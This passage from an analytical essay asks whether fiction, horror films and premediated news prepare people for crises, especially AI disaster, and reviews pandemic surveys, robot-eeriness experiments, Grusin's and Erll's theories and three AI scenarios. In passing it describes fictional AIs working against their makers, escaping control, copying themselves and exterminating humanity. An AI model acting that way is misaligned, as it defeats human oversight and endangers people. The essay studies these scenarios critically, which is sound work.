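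The flight simulator is the weakest part of the comparison. Engineers build simulators from measurements of the real aircraft, and regulators test them before airlines may use them for training. If a simulator recovered from a stall more easily than the aircraft does, pilots would learn a habit that could kill them. A novel can also correct its readers, as *Pride and Prejudice* corrects their view of Darcy, but the author decides what is true in the story, including whether an AI's off switch works.

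Readers do check whether a novel's characters behave like people, and they scorn those who don't. They can judge this because they have dealt with people all their lives. Mar and Oatley argue that a story needs to be realistic about people, not about its setting, so a story on a distant space station may teach more than a pulp novel set in the reader's own town. But readers have no experience of superhuman machines to compare with Skynet, so they are least able to correct a story about AI where they most need it to be right, in how the machine behaves.

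Novelists have the same difficulty. Oatley describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert in which people predicted how they would feel after doing a long, boring task and receiving a prize. Those who were told what the prize was and imagined the experience were too optimistic. Those who knew only how one randomly chosen earlier participant had felt predicted their own feelings fairly well. Gilbert concluded that people should rely less on imagination and more on others who have already had the experience. Oatley replies that fiction can improve the imagination, because it offers more experience and more people to consult than anyone's own life could. This is a good reply for divorce or war, where novelists can draw on what many people have been through, but no one has been through an AI takeover.

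Oatley's more basic answer to the complaint that nobody checks fiction against the facts is that fiction doesn't claim to match them. In his view, non-fiction rests on correspondence, meaning that its statements should agree with the world, and scientists work hard to ensure they do. Fiction rests on coherence, meaning that its parts have to fit together well enough for the reader to get the story running and become absorbed in it. He illustrates this with a conversation he and two colleagues recorded beside a new photocopier. The exact transcript stops making sense after three lines. To make it intelligible, he had to turn it into fiction by adding what the two speakers wanted and what one of them was thinking.

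This answers critics who reject a film because its physics is wrong. It also suggests that fiction could show how a disaster that has never happened might come about. Oatley says that a simulation which runs successfully shows that its parts, interacting as they did, could produce the result. A good novel might show how an AI company full of sensible people could end up releasing something dangerous, and a reader who had thought that impossible would learn that it could happen.

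But readers can't tell from a story's coherence which of two possible futures to prepare for. A story in which the operators shut the machine down in time can be as coherent as one in which they fail. The same problem arises in Oatley's own example of a computer simulation, a program he wrote to answer questions about the shortest routes on Toronto's subway and streetcars. The program contains a list of which stops connect to which. If the list had the stations in the wrong order, the program would run just as smoothly, but it would send people to the wrong part of the city.

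Readers seem to carry errors from stories into real life. Mar and Oatley cite research in which women who read more romance novels had more negative attitudes to condoms and used them less, as one might expect if they had absorbed the genre's idea of being swept away by passion. This is a correlation, and women who dislike condoms may also like romances. But Mar and Oatley also cite experiments in which readers picked up false information from stories, and Wimmer and colleagues note that this happens even when readers know authors don't stick to the truth.

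On Mar and Oatley's account, then, stories about AI are more likely to be useful where they deal with the people around the machine. In *Ex Machina* the programmer, Caleb, is lonely and flattered, and he believes the robot Ava because he wants to. Viewers know enough about loneliness and flattery to judge whether his mistake is believable, but they can't judge in the same way whether Ava is. Some of them might notice if they began to make Caleb's mistake with a chatbot.

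## Whether frightening fiction makes people calmer in a real crisis

A film that teaches its viewers nothing true about machines could still be useful if it taught them to manage their fear. Covid-19 let psychologists test this on people living through a disaster. The best-known test began in April 2020, when Penny Sarchet of *New Scientist* asked Mathias Clasen whether horror fans would cope better than other people, according to Nautilus' *Horror fans have more fun during a pandemic*. Clasen and three colleagues ran a survey that same month.

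### The survey of April 2020

In *Pandemic practice*, Scrivner, Johnson and colleagues (2020) recruited 322 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 310 after exclusions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they were fans of each of ten genres. The researchers were interested only in horror and in a combined measure of zombie, apocalyptic and alien-invasion films, which they called "prepper" genres because all three show a society falling into chaos. They asked about the other genres, including science fiction, to disguise the study's purpose.

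They wrote their own resilience scale because existing ones dealt with single events such as a terrorist attack. Four of its statements measured psychological distress: being more depressed, anxious, or irritable than usual, or sleeping badly. Seven measured what they called positive resilience, such as finding things to laugh about and believing one could get through.

Their preparedness scale had five statements. Three were about foresight: whether people had predicted how bad things would get, whether the consequences had surprised them, and whether they could have imagined such consequences. Another was about being "mentally prepared", and the last was about having known early on what to buy. None covered whether people had actually bought it or kept away from others. A high score mostly means someone wasn't surprised, which is closer to familiarity than to preparedness.

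The table shows how much each outcome changes with a one-point rise in fandom or in morbid curiosity (an interest in learning about dangerous things). All the estimates adjust for age, sex, income and five broad personality traits, and the fandom estimates also adjust for how much people enjoy films and television in general. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real link.

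| | Psychological distress | Positive resilience | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horror fans | −0.10 (p = .006) | 0.03 (p = .225) | 0.05 (p = .134) |
| Fans of zombie, apocalyptic and alien-invasion films | −0.11 (p = .030) | 0.05 (p = .098) | 0.11 (p = .014) |
| Morbidly curious people | −0.06 (p = .483) | 0.20 (p < .001) | 0.02 (p = .841) |

Horror fans reported less distress, but they were not clearly more cheerful or better prepared. Fans of the "prepper" genres reported both less distress and more preparedness. The coefficients seem to be in points on the original scales. If so, someone who strongly agreed that they were a horror fan would score about 0.6 points lower on the seven-point distress scale than someone who strongly disagreed. The link between morbid curiosity and positive resilience partly comes from how resilience was measured, because one of the statements was "I have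 found some aspects of the pandemic to be interesting".

The researchers also asked how many pandemic films people had seen. Those who had seen several or many felt better prepared than the 72 who had seen none. But they were no less distressed, which the researchers had not predicted. This is some evidence against emotional rehearsal, since the films most like the real event should have given the best practice. Perhaps horror trains people to manage fear in general. If so, watching *The Terminator* would not make someone calmer in an AI crisis than watching *Halloween* would.

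The researchers compared five measures of taste or viewing with three outcomes. Six of those 15 comparisons had p-values below .05, and chance alone would produce about one. So some of the associations are probably real, but any single result could be luck, especially the weaker ones.

### Why horror fans might be calmer

Horror fans may be less distressed in a crisis because emotionally steadier people choose horror. The survey controlled for emotional stability, but it measured that trait with only two questions, which leaves plenty of room for error. Scrivner and colleagues concede that another trait, such as a taste for strong sensations, could explain both the fandom and the lower distress. They reply that it is unclear how such a taste would make people more prepared or more positive. But horror fans were not detectably more prepared or more positive. They were less distressed, and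 someone who enjoys being frightened might well find a virus less distressing.

A month later, 244 of the participants gave usable answers to the resilience questions again, and their distress scores correlated at .77 with their earlier ones. The researchers rightly present this as evidence that the scale is reliable, but one would also expect this correlation if the scale largely measured temperament.

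The survey also asked only whether people were fans, not how many films they had watched. Yet Scrivner's doctoral dissertation, which includes the study, later describes people who "watched more movies" with world-ending themes as better prepared. Fans may also get different things out of horror. In *The role of excitement and enjoyment through subjective evaluation* (Kiss, Deak and colleagues, 2024), 558 people rated short horror scenes, and slightly different factors predicted who found them exciting and who enjoyed them.

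Scrivner and colleagues prefer the explanation that horror lets people practice emotion regulation, which means deliberately turning a feeling up or down. The dissertation describes research on visitors to haunted attractions, some of whom ("adrenaline junkies") try to increase their fear while others ("white knucklers") try to control it. The white knucklers more often said they had learned something about themselves, such as that they could handle more than they had thought. If horror helps by giving people practice at calming down, white knucklers should benefit most, but the pandemic survey did not separate the two groups.

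People can also become calmer through habituation, in which a response weakens because the same stimulus keeps coming and nothing bad follows. A woman whose smoke alarm goes off whenever she makes toast will soon stop jumping at the noise. She hasn't become any better at dealing with a fire, and she may stay in bed when there is one. Horror could lower distress through practice or through habituation, and researchers can't tell which from a survey that measures only distress.

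The survey also could not distinguish calm from underreaction. A nurse who has learned to control her fear and a man who thinks the virus is a hoax could get the same distress score. Scrivner recognised this problem and told PsyPost (*Horror fandom linked to reduced psychological distress amid the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2020) that he and his colleagues had launched a further study of whether horror fans were following mask and distancing guidelines "better (or worse)" than other people.

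Self-reported preparedness has its own problem, because people who like stories about the end of the world may also like to remember themselves as having predicted the pandemic, which was easy to believe by late April 2020.

### Later evidence

The nearest thing to a replication is less encouraging. Kubrak (2023), in *Psychological Correlates of Movie Preferences in the Situation of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, analysed answers from 811 people in Russian cities during the first lockdown. People who liked horror also tended to like thrillers, mysteries, disaster films and crime films, so Kubrak treated these as a single taste. This taste had essentially no link with how anxious people felt at the time (standardised coefficient −0.014, where 1 would be a perfect match). People who had it were slightly more likely to cope with problems by avoiding them, and slightly less likely to regard the pandemic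 as critical, though the latter correlation was only −0.072, or about half of one per cent of the variation.

Kubrak interprets this last result as evidence that horror fans withstood the pandemic better, but it is equally consistent with their having played it down. Anxiety was lower among people who liked romantic comedies and melodramas, which are unlikely to serve as rehearsal for a plague. Kubrak suggests that anxious people weren't in the mood for those films, and the same could be true of horror. The study doesn't refute the American result, because it combined horror with crime films and thrillers, but it gives no reason to trust that result more.

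Interviews show that people can react very differently to similar films. *Catharsis Through Cinema* (Testoni, Rossi and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 15 Italians who chose to watch films or series about epidemics during lockdown, including six who watched *Contagion*. One man felt better after seeing scientists work on the problem. Another said his viewing gave him "a lot of anxiety" because it made him realise that he could spread a virus by holding a pole on a bus. His anxiety may have been more useful than the first man's comfort if he washed his hands more often afterwards.

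Experiments suggest that training can reduce fear, at least in some people. *An online game-based cognitive bias modification for interpretation (CBM-I) program* tested a game meant to reduce fear of Covid-19 by changing how players interpreted situations. Compared with a control group, players who were already fairly resilient became less afraid, but those with low resilience showed no significant benefit. If horror films worked the same way, they would be least helpful to the people who find a crisis hardest.

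*Sadness and being moved after tragic narrative exposure show opposing associations* (Zhou, Wu and Zhu, September 2026) reports an experiment in which 164 people were given a tragic animation, a tragic text or a neutral documentary. Those who felt sadder afterwards rated their own resilience lower, while those who felt more moved rated it higher, though the second link was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for general mood. This suggests that the same story could steady some people and unsettle others, but the study used tragedy rather than horror and measured resilience at the time rather than in a later crisis.

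Doherty and Giordano (2020), in *What we may learn*, argue that viewers of pandemic films mentally rehearse fear, confusion and isolation. They also describe an experiment in which imagining a problem improved people's ability to solve it, but only if they imagined the steps they thought they would need to take themselves. Picturing a magical solution didn't help. They admit that nobody had shown whether watching a character take the steps works as well.

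### A story that made a robot less eerie

Fiction might also make people calmer by making something new seem less strange. Robots are a convenient way to test this because of the "uncanny valley", the hypothesis that robots become more appealing as they look more human, until they look almost human and become eerie. A good example is the Telenoid, a remote-controlled robot with a bald white head, a face of no particular age or sex, and stumps in place of limbs.

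Mara and Appel (2015), in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, had 75 people meet a Telenoid robot. Beforehand, some read a short story about it, some read a factual leaflet, and some read nothing. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie. OnFiction (2015), a blog about the psychology of fiction, adds that they found it more appealing than the other two groups did. The comparison with the leaflet group makes it less likely that information alone produced the effect.

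Mara and Appel explain the result by the need for meaning. People become uneasy when something doesn't fit their picture of the world, and a Telenoid, which has a human face and no arms, fits neither "person" nor "machine". A story gives it a place in that picture. People could also get used to a Telenoid without a story, but that would take repeated meetings, and a single story made a difference at the first one.

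This experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect than the pandemic survey, because the researchers controlled what people read. It also shows that a feeling can carry over from a story to a real encounter. But each condition had only about 25 people, and the story was about the same robot they met soon afterwards. The Telenoid wasn't dangerous, so the experiment could not show whether the story made anyone better at judging danger.

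People can become less uneasy about a robot without understanding it any better. In three studies, the third among hotel guests in Japan who dealt with real robots, Yam et al. (2021) found that humanlike robots seemed less uncanny to people who denied that the robots had feelings. A story can also make a robot less eerie, but in both cases people feel calmer without learning whether the robot is safe.

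Whether losing that unease is a good thing depends on what caused it. Eeriness is mostly a reaction to how a robot looks, which is a poor guide to the risk, and an AI agent deleting files on a server has no face. A hospital patient who stops minding a robot's odd appearance may judge it more fairly. But unease can also prompt useful questions, such as who is operating a Telenoid, since its voice belongs to a person somewhere else. A patient who had read a charming story about the robot might not think to ask, and a manufacturer could take advantage of this by supplying the story with the product.

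### What this would mean for viewers of AI films

If these results carried over to AI, fans of *The Terminator* might be less surprised by an AI disaster than other people and sleep a little better during it. People who grew up watching Data in *Star Trek* might feel more at ease with humanlike machines. Both kinds of fiction could make viewers calmer, but nothing in the evidence suggests that these viewers would know what to do.

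Calm would help some people more than others. An engineer trying to shut down a system that is copying itself to other computers needs to stay calm, but an employee deciding whether a small oddity is worth waking someone up for may do better with a little more fear. Habituation would be most dangerous for the employee, because years of watching films about machines rebelling could make a real warning seem too familiar to take seriously.

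Research still lacks an experiment that measures calm and judgement together. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to watch several weeks of AI disaster films, films about friendly robots, or films about something else. Months later, the volunteers would run a simulated AI system that sometimes develops a dangerous fault and sometimes only behaves strangely. If disaster films teach people to manage fear, their viewers should be calmer than the others and just as quick to stop the dangerous system. If the films merely habituate them, they should be calmer but slower to stop it. The experiment would need about 800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the 0.14 standard deviations that Wimmer and colleagues found for reading fiction. Each group would then be more than twice the size of the entire April 2020 survey.

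## Premediation, or covering the future before it happens

Richard Grusin, an American media scholar, argues that since about 2001 the American news media have repeatedly shown audiences possible disasters in advance, so that no disaster can take the country by surprise again. He calls this premediation, meaning that media versions of possible futures circulate before those futures happen. He introduced the idea, which concerns news more than fiction, in a 2004 article and developed it in a 2010 book, *Premediation: Affect and Mediality After 9/11*. If he is right, such coverage could protect a whole public from shock even if it teaches people nothing about what to do.

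### From remediation to premediation

Grusin and Jay David Bolter had earlier written a book about remediation, the reuse of one medium's forms and content in another. *Premediation*, Barreneche's (2011) review of the later book, gives the example of email, which remediates letter writing. Bolter and Grusin thought people want two incompatible things from media. They want a medium to disappear, so that they seem to see the thing itself directly, as with a painting in perspective or a virtual reality headset. They also want media to multiply, as on a news channel that shows a presenter, a map, a live picture and moving text at once.

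In *A Remediated, Premediated, and Transmediated Conversation with Richard Grusin (Part Three)* (2011), Grusin told Jenkins that people in the 1990s saw the multiplication of media as the opposite of reality, but that in the new century it became the sign that something was real. He cited the television thriller *24*, which conveyed real time by adding more media to the screen. He also called premediation the main form remediation now takes.

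In premediation, journalists use the forms of ordinary news reporting to cover an event that hasn't happened. *Premediation and Social Justice (1)* (Grusin, 2014) connects this with a succession of media, in which newspapers concentrated on what had just happened, television on what was happening live, and networked news on what was to come. A change of emphasis is plausible, but this account is too neat, since newspapers have always speculated about wars and elections.

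### September 2001 as a media shock

Television producers usually know roughly what they are about to show live. When a bomb goes off without warning, crews arrive later and film the smoke and ambulances. On 11 September 2001, cameras were already trained on the burning north tower of the World Trade Center when a second plane hit the south tower. Millions of people saw it at the same moment as the presenters, who understood no more than they did. PopMatters' *The End of the Push-Button War* described 36 hours of improvised, error-prone broadcasting with hardly any commercials, and more fear than its writer had ever seen communicated through television.

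Grusin calls this a media shock. He rejects accounts that treat the attacks mainly as spectacle, because he thinks they overlook what media do. He argues that American culture responded by trying to ensure that nobody would experience a catastrophe so suddenly again. In another review, *Premediation*, Parikka quotes him as saying that the aim was to "maintain a low level of fear in the present" and so prevent another such shock.

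Suppose fear runs from 0 to 10. On 10 September 2001 a typical viewer is at 1, and the next morning she jumps to 9. Over the following years she watches experts discuss dirty bombs, poisoned reservoirs and anthrax. Most of these threats fade, but others replace them, so her fear settles at about 3. When something terrible does happen, she has been half expecting it, so her fear rises only to 7. The shock is smaller, but she has been mildly anxious for years, and if the disaster never comes, that anxiety brings her no benefit.

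Nobody has shown that fear works this way. Mohr (2010), in *Premediating the Future in an Era of Securitization*, reports Grusin's view that the media, paradoxically, reduce collective anxiety by invoking the worst. But Barreneche quotes him as saying that premediation also continues to promote insecurity. Grusin supports these claims about people's feelings mainly by interpreting broadcasts. In the American survey of April 2020, people who had watched pandemic films were no less distressed than others. That gives some reason for doubt, though Grusin could fairly answer that he was writing about news.

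### Why premediation is not prediction

Grusin (2010), in *Remediating 9/11*, associates prediction with the idea that the future will settle into one definite outcome. A forecast that a storm will hit Miami on Tuesday, for example, is wrong if the storm hits Havana on Thursday. Premediation instead involves many possible futures, which affect people in the present whether or not they happen.

Premediation therefore doesn't have to be right. Pärn (2021), in *Towards the semiotics of the future*, explains that its aim is to make an event look foreseen once it happens. The surest way to do this is to cover every possibility. If a channel has discussed attacks on a port, a stadium, a power station and a subway, an attack on any of them will seem to have been foreseen, even though the channel never said which to expect.

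Premediation also has to look like the coverage that would follow the real event. Before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, cable news channels discussed the war using the same maps, retired generals, split-screen debates and video clips that they used once it had begun. Grusin thinks this made the war feel already under way. He recalls that most of the Europeans he spoke to who had marched against it that February admitted that protesting had felt futile even at the time. He says there was little uproar when the invasion came.

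By this standard, most forecasts don't count. Grusin has said that a weather map forecasting a hurricane looks different from reports of the damage, and that an opinion poll is premediation only if the channel displays it on the kind of map it will use on election night. The restriction is useful because the word would otherwise cover every statement about the future. But he doesn't always keep to it. His blog post *Premediating Sandy* (2012) applies the word broadly to media coverage of an approaching "Frankenstorm".

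People sometimes premediate an event because they want to prevent it. *Paranoia and Premediation* (Stevenson, 2008) describes a video Grusin posted about the fear that George W. Bush would declare an emergency and stay in office after his term ended on 20 January 2009. Grusin wondered whether exposing the scenario could pre-empt it. Later in 2008, the campaign group MoveOn sent its supporters a mock news report of Barack Obama losing the election, to get them to vote. Grusin thought this was brilliant but conceded that it would probably be impossible to tell whether it worked. People who write about AI catastrophe in the hope of averting it would probably be unable to tell either.

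### What Astrid Erll means by the same word

Astrid Erll, who studies collective memory at Goethe University Frankfurt, uses "premediation" to mean that existing stories and images shape how people experience and describe later events. Her example in *Traumatic pasts, literary afterlives, and transcultural memory* is the 1857 revolt against British rule in northern India. Earlier stories about the "Black Hole of Calcutta", a cell in which British prisoners had died in 1756, influenced how people told the story of the revolt. The revolt then supplied a pattern for later events, including the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which troops under British command shot hundreds of unarmed Indians. Defenders of the officer who gave the order said he had prevented a second Mutiny. The Victorians who wrote about 1857 had influenced how people described the massacre without trying to prepare anyone for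 it.

In *The hidden power of implicit collective memory*, Erll (2022) suggests how this happens. People pick up plots, stereotypes and images without noticing, forget where they got them, and later use them to interpret something new. Repetition makes an idea familiar, and people easily mistake familiarity for truth. They may also forget whether an idea came from the news or a film. Part of her evidence comes from priming experiments, and she acknowledges that researchers have failed to replicate many of the more spectacular ones.

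Nobody had adequately premediated the attacks of September 2001 in Grusin's sense, which is why they came as such a shock, but Hollywood had been premediating them in Erll's sense for decades. Audiences had watched a skyscraper burn in *The Towering Inferno* and aliens blow up the Empire State Building in *Independence Day* (1996), and many people who saw the towers fall said it was like a film. Both claims can be true because viewers could already have an image for what they were seeing and still be horrified by it.

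*The Terminator* premediates AI disaster in Erll's sense, since journalists and their audiences use it to interpret real machines. It hardly does so in Grusin's sense, because cinema audiences know they are watching fiction. Pärn points out that people treat an imagined future as non-fiction when they see it in a news programme, which makes it plausible in a way that a film's future isn't. So decades of films about killer machines could leave the public familiar with images of AI disaster but still unprotected from the shock of a real one. Premediation in Grusin's sense would require news coverage of a possible AI disaster before it happened.

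### What could count against the theory

It is hard to say what would prove Grusin wrong. *Premediation and Social Justice (2)* (Grusin, 2014) discusses the weeks before a grand jury decided whether to charge Darren Wilson, a white police officer who had killed Michael Brown, a black teenager, in Ferguson, Missouri. Television channels showed pictures of violence from the previous summer alongside warnings of more. Grusin says this coverage was meant to prepare the public for a decision not to charge Wilson, and that it would have caused harm, including stirring up racist attitudes, even if no violence had followed. The jury didn't charge Wilson, and protests spread across the country. Grusin therefore finds premediation at work both in 2003, when little uproar followed, and in 2014, when a great deal did.

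He also credits the Occupy Wall Street protesters of 2011 with a "virtual" occupation that had real emotional force, although they never occupied Wall Street itself. His video about Bush raises the same difficulty. Bush left office on time, which one would expect whether exposing the scenario had prevented it or there had never been any danger.

Parts of the theory can be tested, even if Grusin hasn't tested them. Researchers could count the scenarios a channel broadcast before an event and measure how closely they resembled what happened. They could also survey the same people before and after the event. If heavy viewers of the advance coverage were just as shocked as people who had seen none of it, Grusin would be wrong about shock, though he might still be right about how journalists behave.

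Grusin's strongest claim, quoted by Barreneche, is that it has become impossible for anything "to happen outside its premediation". This is harder to defend. Barreneche finds it compelling but underdeveloped, with examples that Grusin lists without analysing. The media theorist Mark Hansen has asked what room it leaves for individual autonomy. According to Mohr, Grusin replies that minds have evolved together with technology, so no mind has ever reasoned outside the habits its media gave it. This reply answers the objection but makes the theory less informative. If media have shaped all human thought in advance, saying that they have shaped people's fear of AI adds nothing.

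Another objection is that Grusin based the theory on one country in one decade. Parikka notes that Grusin admits the book is primarily about America. In 2004 Grusin called premediation a fundamentally American response to the attacks, but Mohr reports that by 2010 he thought it had begun earlier. In the book's last chapter, *Conclusion*, Grusin (2010) adds hurricanes, the financial crisis and protests in Iran, all as American media covered them. Barreneche extends the idea to coverage of the Arab uprisings of 2011, and Pärn to coverage of Covid-19 around the world.

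These extensions are good evidence that journalists outside the post-2001 United States also spend a lot of time on possible futures, but they don't show that this protects anyone. Moving the start date back also weakens the original explanation, because if premediation existed before September 2001, the attacks can only have intensified it. A theory of AI coverage doesn't depend on the attacks, however, since it requires only a feared event that journalists and others can cover before it happens.

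### Three reports from AI's future

In 2025 and 2026 three groups of writers described an AI disaster as if it had already happened or were happening. *AI 2027* is an online scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It narrates the next few years in the present tense, often month by month, with charts that change as the reader scrolls. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. In late 2027 a whistleblower reveals that the newest system seems to be working against the company, and the story splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain presses on and the AI eventually exterminates humanity. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and regains control, which leaves a small committee with enormous power.

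*AI 2027* looks something like a running news report, but it was meant to predict events accurately, which Grusin's premediators don't need to do. It could therefore be wrong in a way that a television channel broadcasting fifty different AI futures could not, because the channel wouldn't be predicting any one of them. When Kokotajlo said later in 2025 that events seemed to be running somewhat slower than the scenario, he was admitting an error of timing.

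In May 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The same worry drives OpenBrain towards disaster in the scenario. Vance may have had this worry before he read it, and one interview is weak evidence, but he evidently knew of the danger and had no plan for it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also run role-playing exercises based on the scenario, which require more of people than reading does.

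*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Most of the book is argument, but the middle tells the story of Sable, an AI that escapes its maker's control and causes human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow this story. They compare themselves to a spectator who can't predict the moves in a chess game between an amateur and a far stronger player, but can predict who will win. Like Grusin's scenarios, their story doesn't have to be right in its details, but it does have to be right about the ending, so they too are making a prediction.

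The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* looks less like news than *AI 2027* does. The narrator knows what the AI, Sable, is planning, which no reporter could, and by the end nobody is left to report anything. Any attempt to premediate extinction has this last problem, because premediation imitates the news coverage that would follow an event, and no coverage would follow extinction. There would also be no survivors to spare from shock. At most, premediation could prepare people for the events leading up to extinction. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, but its sales don't show what readers did afterward.

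*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published by the investment research firm Citrini Research on 22 February 2026, fits Grusin's description most closely. It is written as a financial memo from June 2028. In the memo, AI works as intended. Companies use it to replace office workers, who then spend less, which pushes other companies to cut costs by buying more AI. Unemployment passes 10 per cent and the American stock market falls by more than a third. The introduction describes this as a scenario, not a prediction. If such a crash happened, investors would read memos much like this one.

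The next day the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points, or about 1.7 per cent. Shares in DoorDash and American Express, which the memo had named, fell much further. Many reporters blamed the memo, but investors were also worried about new American tariffs, and IBM's shares dropped steeply after an announcement by the AI company Anthropic. A fairer test of the memo's effect would compare the companies it named with similar ones it left out. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, soon published a rebuttal whose title played on the original.

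If the memo caused even part of the fall, it supports Grusin's idea that a possible future can affect the present whether or not it comes about. He made a similar claim about the $700 billion bank rescue that Congress approved in 2008, which he saw as a response to a premediated catastrophe. But Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, had already collapsed, so Congress also had a real catastrophe to respond to. The Citrini memo is a clearer example because the mass unemployment it described hadn't happened.

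But the memo doesn't seem to have softened any shock. Investors were jolted, although a public already living with a low level of fear should have shrugged. Perhaps they hadn't encountered this particular future often enough. If so, a second memo of the same quality should move prices less than the first, which researchers could test. Some of the people who sold may also be slightly better prepared, because a fund with less money in DoorDash would lose less if the crash comes, but an office worker who read the memo and worried about her job got no such benefit.

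### Many scenarios or a few plots

Grusin's theory requires a wide range of futures, and these three texts don't provide that range. *AI 2027* and the story of Sable are both about loss of control. The Citrini memo is closer to the gradual erosion of human influence, since a long series of sensible business decisions leads to a result nobody wanted. None of the three is mainly about misuse or accidents, although both could happen without a superhuman machine. The *AI 2027* group offered prizes for alternative scenarios, which suggests they saw the need for more.

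The public may imagine just as narrow a range of futures. Qubit's *Az AI-katasztrófáról kész történeteink vannak, de a pozitív jövőt nehezen tudjuk elképzelni* ("We have ready-made stories about AI catastrophe, but find it hard to imagine the positive future") reports a study of Hungarian university students. Researchers interviewed 30 in 2021–2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and another 30 in 2024–2025. The students easily described bad futures in detail, including robot uprisings, dictatorship by machines, and people losing their work and usefulness. Many mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror* without prompting. They described good futures more briefly and vaguely, mostly as the present with better healthcare and less housework.

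Most of the students used the films to think about what might go wrong, without expecting them to come true. Even those who had never seen the films knew the plots from memes and conversation. This is premediation in Erll's sense, and it is more sensible than critics of such films often assume. Everyday use of chatbots made AI seem less remote to the second group but did little to widen the range of societies they could imagine. A sample of sixty students in one country can't show what people elsewhere think, but the disasters they described are strikingly similar to those in the few films that American journalists also mention.

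News coverage may not add much variety. Qubit notes that warnings of existential danger were prominent in the media in autumn 2026, and that AI companies can gain from issuing them because a product that might end civilisation seems important. Other companies gain by playing the danger down. *Predictions Without Futures*, an essay in the journal *History and Theory*, goes further, arguing that today's visions of technology impose "closure and sameness" and treat social problems only as things to calculate and control.

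Yet Grusin's own best example also covered a narrow range of futures. The scenarios for Iraq differed over how the war might go, but hardly any showed the troops coming home without fighting. Barreneche quotes Grusin as saying that the sheer number of scenarios made the war seem inevitable.

Scenarios about AI could have the same effect. In all three texts, companies build far more capable systems within a few years, even in the gentler ending of *AI 2027*, where the company slows down but later proceeds more safely. A reader of all three might conclude that such systems are inevitable and that only their consequences are undecided. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, want an international halt to the work. If Grusin is right about Iraq, it would help their cause to publish equally vivid stories in which governments stop it in time. To test for this effect, researchers could ask readers before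 and after each text whether they think anybody could stop AI development.

Grusin has suggested that protesters might turn premediation against governments, though he added in an email discussion that whether this could work was beyond his expertise.

### Protection from shock

If premediation worked for AI as Grusin thinks it worked for terrorism, a company's announcement that it had lost control of a system would alarm the public but not stun it. That could help, because shocked governments can act rashly. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States invaded Afghanistan within a month and Iraq within two years. But a public that has expected an event for years may also accept it too easily, as Grusin thinks Americans did with the invasion of Iraq. People might wearily treat the loss of control as inevitable when they ought to be demanding action.

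Protection from shock is at best a form of resilience, and preparedness requires much more. Before Hurricane Sandy reached New York in October 2012, the city shut down its subway and ordered people to leave low-lying areas. Talk of a "Frankenstorm" may have made some residents more willing to go, but it couldn't show which streets would flood. For that, officials needed roughly accurate forecasts of where and when the storm would arrive. They also needed shelters, transport and the authority to order an evacuation.

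Grusin has argued that premediation could help prevent disasters too. On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit, although his father had already reported concerns about him to an American embassy. *NCTC's failure to premediate terrorism* (2009), another post on Grusin's blog, argues that the security agencies looked for connections in their data when they should have used it to generate as many future scenarios as possible, and that they thought too much about data and too little about feeling.

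The remark about feeling is a good one, because a father frightened enough to report his own son is a warning sign even if he has few facts to offer. More scenarios would not have helped in the same way. If analysts list 1,000 possible attacks, have time to investigate 20 and can't tell which are likelier, they have a 2 per cent chance of investigating the right one, assuming it is on the list. To do better, they would have to predict which attacks were most likely.

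## Sociotechnical imaginaries and how visions enter institutions

Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard University and her colleague Sang-Hyun Kim try to explain how an imagined future comes to shape what officials can do, which Grusin's theory of premediation doesn't explain. They work in science and technology studies, a field that examines how science and society shape each other, and they call the visions they study sociotechnical imaginaries.

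### What the definition requires

*Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for the ideas of social life and social order that nations build into their scientific and technological projects. In 2015 Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", based on a shared idea of a social order that science and technology could bring about and that would support them in turn. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 papers on the subject, explains that the new definition also covers imaginaries held by companies, social movements and professional bodies.

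Because an imaginary must be "collectively held", Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society says in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries* that one person's vision counts only if others adopt it and start working to make it real. It is less clear how many people must share it. Carrigan (2021), in *The voyages of concepts*, raises the related problem of how much people who supposedly share an imaginary can differ. In practice, a vision treated as collective can be mainly that of the people in charge. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* finds that national policy marginalized residents' own visions in Buan, a rural South Korean town where people fought over a planned nuclear waste repository from 2003 to 2005.

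A vision is institutionally stabilised when it outlasts its proposer's enthusiasm because a ministry, a budget or a training course depends on it. People perform it publicly when they act on it where others can see, for instance by opening a power station or deciding a lawsuit. Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff* notes that Jasanoff recommends studying court cases, since judges must choose between rival ideas of the good and often reaffirm the dominant one.

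The word "desirable" makes the theory hard to apply to AI catastrophe, which nobody desires. Jasanoff accepts that fears accompany these visions but thinks the visions begin with hope for a better future. A feared future can still be part of an imaginary if the hoped-for order is meant to prevent it. A picture of machines exterminating humanity is not an imaginary in her sense, but a picture of a world where an international agency can halt any dangerous AI project would be one if governments adopted it and started building the agency.

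### The atom in South Korea and the United States

Jasanoff describes four phases in the life of an imaginary: origins, embedding, resistance and extension. An imaginary may start with one person or a small group, and Stephen Hilgartner calls it a vanguard vision at that stage. South Korea's nuclear programme, one of Jasanoff and Kim's two cases, shows how the later phases can unfold.

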